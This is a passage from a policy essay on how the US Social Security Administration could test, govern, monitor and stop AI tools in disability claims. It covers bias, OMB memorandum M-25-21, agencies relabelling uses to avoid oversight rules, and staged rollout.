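The other objection to approving claims automatically is that examiners may read the remaining claims less carefully. After the program makes its 404 approvals, only about 6 percent of the remaining claims merit approval, compared with 38 percent before, so an examiner who knows this will expect to deny almost every one. If examiners then missed half of the 38 deserving claims still in the pile instead of a fifth, they would wrongly deny 19 people instead of 8. With the stricter version of the program, 27 percent of the remaining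 claims would still merit approval, so examiners would have more reason to read carefully.

SSA could reduce the problem by sending examiners a random tenth of the claims that the program would have approved, without marking them as such. Examiners could no longer assume that the program had rejected every file they received. SSA would also learn how often examiners disagreed with the approvals.

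An automatic approval can still harm the claimant. If the program approves Dunn's claim but sets the start of her disability eight months too late, she could lose months of benefits. SSA should therefore let the program approve claims only from the earliest possible date, the same limit it already places on examiners who approve claims alone.

The National Academy of Social Insurance task force would probably reject even that version, since it opposes all fully automated benefit decisions. Its objection is weaker for approvals, because a person who gets everything she asked for has lost little by not having an examiner read her file. The task force wants SSA to use AI to find deserving claims sooner. It estimates that 48 percent of appealed first denials end in approval. A program that flagged such claims for a second look would help these claimants without making any decisions.

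### How bias gets in

Dunn would probably not be among the 150 clearest claims. Her file has a seven-month gap, conflicting opinions from two doctors and no notes from her counsellor. Programs approve strong files, and people with good insurance and regular doctors tend to have stronger files than equally sick people without them.

A model trained on past decisions can turn that difference into a rule. Suppose 100 insured and 100 uninsured people apply, and 40 in each group are disabled. Examiners correctly approve 36 of the 40 disabled people with insurance but only 24 of the 40 without it, because the other 16 have records too thin to prove their claims. A model trained on these results will learn that uninsured applicants are a third less likely to succeed. Deleting the insurance field won't help, because the model can still learn the pattern from the length of the file. When SSA tests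 the model against similar past decisions, it will count the model as accurate for repeating the examiners' mistaken denials.

The Quick Disability Determinations model may favour some groups in this way. SSA hired the research firm Abt Associates to check it for bias. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance task force, Abt found that the model selected mostly cancer claims, and that Black and Hispanic people were underrepresented among the claimants selected. Abt did not reach a definite conclusion about bias. A model designed to find conditions that are easy to prove will select many cancer claims, and the groups may also differ in which diseases they have or how early doctors diagnose them.

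SSA has not collected data on race and ethnicity for decades, which makes differences between these groups very hard to measure. It could ask the Census Bureau to match the claims with the Bureau's own records and return only group totals. SSA can already compare people with and without a lawyer, people in rural and urban areas, and people with different conditions. These comparisons matter because an average can hide a large difference. If a program is right about 95 percent of 800 physical claims but only 70 percent of 200 psychiatric ones, its overall accuracy is still 90 percent. The task force reports medical experts' warning that mental health has fewer AI applications because those claims are more complex.

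Errors can also depend on how people apply. The Social Security Administration's older AI inventory includes a program that reads handwriting on standard forms. People without a computer are more likely to fill in a form by hand, and people with a tremor are more likely to write illegibly. If the program misreads "can't lift" as "can lift", it harms the people who already have the most trouble applying.

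One useful test would run the program on complete files of people who clearly qualify. Testers would then remove pages until each file looked like that of a person who had lost her health insurance, and run the program again. The program should respond to the thinner file by asking for more evidence. If it switches to "not disabled", it has treated missing records as evidence of good health. The task force recommends that programs be trained to identify underdeveloped claims and suggest what would complete them. It also wants SSA to make reducing bias a goal, which is realistic in one respect, because testers can give a program the same file a thousand times, changing one detail each time.

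### What the federal rules require

The main federal rules are in Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB told agencies to adopt AI faster but to take extra care with high-impact uses. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, a person's access to critical government services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding who gets critical federal benefits.

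For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world results;
- complete an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the costs and the possible effects on people's rights;
- monitor how the AI performs and look for harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
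- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency must test an AI tool even if the vendor keeps its code secret. It must either query the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the impact assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

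The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. SSA could plausibly call its backlog such an impediment, but it would have to do so publicly.

These rules would catch some careless projects, but they set no minimum accuracy. A program that wrongly denied 38 people in every 1,000 could pass if an official accepted the risk. None of the seven requirements makes SSA tell Dunn that it used AI on her claim, so she might appeal without knowing what to challenge. She could not sue under the memorandum, because it creates no rights for the public.

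The National Academy of Social Insurance task force's guardrails would fill several of these gaps. The task force wants people outside SSA to evaluate the tools, and suggests an AI ethics officer, an advisory group convened by the National Academies or an independent panel. SSA would explain to applicants when it uses AI. Contractors would have to make clear what their tools' output is based on. SSA would collect only the personal data a tool needs and use it only for that purpose. The task force sets no pass mark either, so SSA would still have to choose one.

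### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met the requirements, and had to stop any high-impact use that did not. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies about the deadline. The Labor Department had complied. The Energy Department had relabelled two deployed high-impact uses so that the requirements no longer applied. Several large departments did not reply. Hardly any agency had used a waiver, possibly because relabelling a use is easier.

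The Social Security Administration publishes a compliance plan under the memorandum, along with its AI strategy and inventory. The plan sets out how the agency intends to follow the rules, but it does not show that a particular tool has passed a test. Evidence of that would have to come from the tool's inventory entry or the test results.

Only nine of SSA's 33 listed AI uses are labeled high-impact. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 17 of the 33 support service delivery or benefits processing, so at least eight of those 17 lack that label. Leaving it off may be right for a program that routes phone calls, but it would be wrong for one that changes which pages a judge reads.

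Federal agencies reported completing pre-deployment testing for only 45 of 445 high-impact AI uses and gave no answer for 318. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, the independent register that compiled these counts, does not take a blank to mean that no testing was done. The counts may be out of date, because FedScoop reported in April that VA had posted an updated inventory with the compliance fields filled in for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. Still, Brookings found required information missing for more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses. The register's totals do not show how SSA's nine high-impact uses compare.

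The Social Security Administration (SSA) still seems to be working out its approach. In its August request for ideas, four months after the deadline, it asked for "governance models that balance speed of deployment with accountability, transparency, and public trust". Its latest inventory lists only one agentic use, a tool for its programmers that is not yet deployed and not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *SSA seeks direction for new enterprise AI strategy*. An agent that decided when to stop asking a counsellor for Dunn's records would deserve much closer attention.

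### When "support" escapes the rules

SSA could keep nearly any disability tool out of the high-impact category by arguing that the tool only supports a judge. The Technology Modernization Fund already describes the IMAGEN project as using AI to "support" claim processing. If the judge's own analysis is the principal basis for denying Dunn's claim, the memorandum doesn't require testing of the program that found the 31 notes of a normal gait but missed page 612.

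The Department of Health and Human Services has argued this way about a Palantir system that extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families. Under the Biden administration's rules, the department classified the system as affecting safety. It now says the system is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and is not a principal basis for decisions, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* SSA could make almost the same argument about a program that extracts a claimant's limits from medical notes.

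Federal agencies have listed 110 AI uses as presumed high-impact but decided that they are not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that many did so on the grounds that the AI's output was not a principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

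The exemption has a sensible purpose, because an agency that had to assess every spell-checker in depth would do it badly. But a judge's signature is not enough for SSA to exempt a tool. Under Vought's text, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Its output also needs to be only "a" principal basis for the decision, and a decision can have several.

SSA could find out whether a tool affects decisions by giving 100 closed files to judges who have the tool and the same files to judges who don't. If the two groups reach different outcomes more often than two groups without the tool would, the tool is affecting decisions, and SSA should test it as high-impact regardless of how it is labeled. In the Schufa case, the EU court similarly looked at how far the bank relied on the score.

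Two other gaps are harder to close. Under OMB's reporting guidance, agencies may report many uses of off-the-shelf commercial products in a consolidated list. That list could include a staff chatbot even if a decision writer uses it to summarise medical files. The memorandum's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

eCAT, the program that leads state examiners through the five steps, probably falls into the second gap. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) points out that examiners must use eCAT, and that its screens determine what options they see and in what order they consider evidence. SSA once changed the program so that examiners could not accidentally base a decision on rule 204.00, the grid rule for people who can still do heavy work. That may well have prevented mistakes, but it changed how every examiner applied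 a regulation without amending the regulation, and a flawed change would have reached them all just as quickly. SSA should test software like this for its effect on decisions, even if nobody would call it AI.

### A silent trial and a blind comparison

A sensible first test is a silent trial, where the program can do no harm. It would process current claims while examiners and judges worked as usual, without seeing its output. SSA would store each answer with the version of the program that produced it, and could later compare the answers with decisions and appeals that the program had not influenced. The trial would also show how the program handles crooked faxes and 1,000-page files, which vendors tend to avoid in demonstrations.

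SSA should also include some closed files in which staff have already marked every note about sitting, standing and lifting, and count how many of those notes the program finds. It should publish the pass mark before the test, because managers who already know that the program found, say, 83 percent of the notes will be tempted to decide that 83 percent is enough.

The next step would be a blind comparison, in which three experienced adjudicators each decide the same 400 closed files without seeing the original decision, the program's answer or one another's work. At four hours a file, this would take 4,800 hours, or less than three years of one person's working time. That is little work for testing a tool that might affect two million claims a year.

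With 400 files, SSA could measure an error rate of about 10 percent to within 3 percentage points. If only 40 of them concerned depression, the margin for that group would be about 9 points, too wide to tell a good program from a bad one. SSA should therefore include extra files from small groups and from people with little medical evidence.

Other judges would then decide the same files in the usual time, half of the judges with the program and half without. SSA should compare these two groups with each other and with the panel. Testing the program alone is not enough, because a program that is right 85 percent of the time can help judges who catch its mistakes and harm the work of judges who don't, as the food stamp experiment showed with caseworkers. SSA should look closely at the files where the program is wrong, because a good average could hide a large drop in the judges' accuracy on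 those files.

### Releasing the program in stages

If the judges do better with the program, SSA could release it in a few hearing offices chosen at random. Volunteers would be a poor choice because offices that like software may differ from the rest in other ways. The same problem weakened SSA's study of Insight. The offices could start with a version that only finds pages and lists conflicts in the evidence. SSA should have the program propose findings only after showing that the simpler version helps.

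Some offices should go without the program for at least a year, so that SSA has a fair comparison while appeals are decided. Managers will dislike this if the program saves time. But if every office had it, SSA would struggle to tell whether a change in the number of denials was due to the program, the economy or a new policy.

OMB exempts small, temporary pilots from the minimum requirements if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still follow the requirements where practicable. SSA should not use this exemption for disability decisions, because a wrongful denial during a pilot harms the claimant as much as any other. OMB also says people should be able to opt out of a pilot when possible. That option would help Dunn only if she knew about the pilot and could decline it without losing her place in the queue.

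### Monitoring and stopping

After release, the program influences SSA's ordinary decisions, so they no longer provide an independent check on it. SSA would need to keep giving a random sample of files to a second adjudicator who doesn't use the program. A useful measure is the share of denials that the second adjudicator would have approved, compared with the same share in offices without the program. SSA can make this comparison without knowing who is truly disabled.

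SSA should also rerun the 400 test files whenever the vendor updates the model. Even an unchanged program can become less accurate when the records change. Clinics are adopting AI that writes or edits their notes (the subject of the National Academies workshop in April), so a program tested on notes from 2024 may misread notes from 2027. SSA should therefore regularly replace some of the test files with newer ones.

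SSA needs a stopping rule before anything goes wrong. Vought requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that does not perform "at an appropriate level", but does not define that level. Suppose second adjudicators would normally approve 10 percent of the claims that were denied. If SSA checked 400 denials a month, it would expect 40 disagreements. That count would typically vary by about six by chance, so SSA might set the limit at 58, three times that distance above 40, to avoid stopping the tool because of chance alone.

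Suppose an update raises the true disagreement rate to 13 percent. SSA would expect 52 disagreements a month, which is still below the limit, and would take about six months on average to cross it. If the program affected 100,000 denials a month, that delay would add about 18,000 denials of claims that a second adjudicator would have approved. With 1,600 checks a month, the limit would be 196 and the expected count 208, so SSA would have about an 80 percent chance of stopping the program in the first month. Even at four hours a file, those checks would require only about 43 full-time employees.

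An official who has no target for completed cases should have the power to switch the program off. SSA would then need to find everyone whose claim the faulty version had affected, so it must record the version used on each claim. Its regulations let it reopen a decision within twelve months for any reason, and later in some circumstances. It should contact these claimants itself, because Dunn could not know that an update in March had affected her denial in May.

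SSA also needs enough staff to do the work without the program. If it has cut staff because of the time the program was supposed to save, switching the program off would add months to the wait for a decision, and managers would have a strong reason to leave it running.
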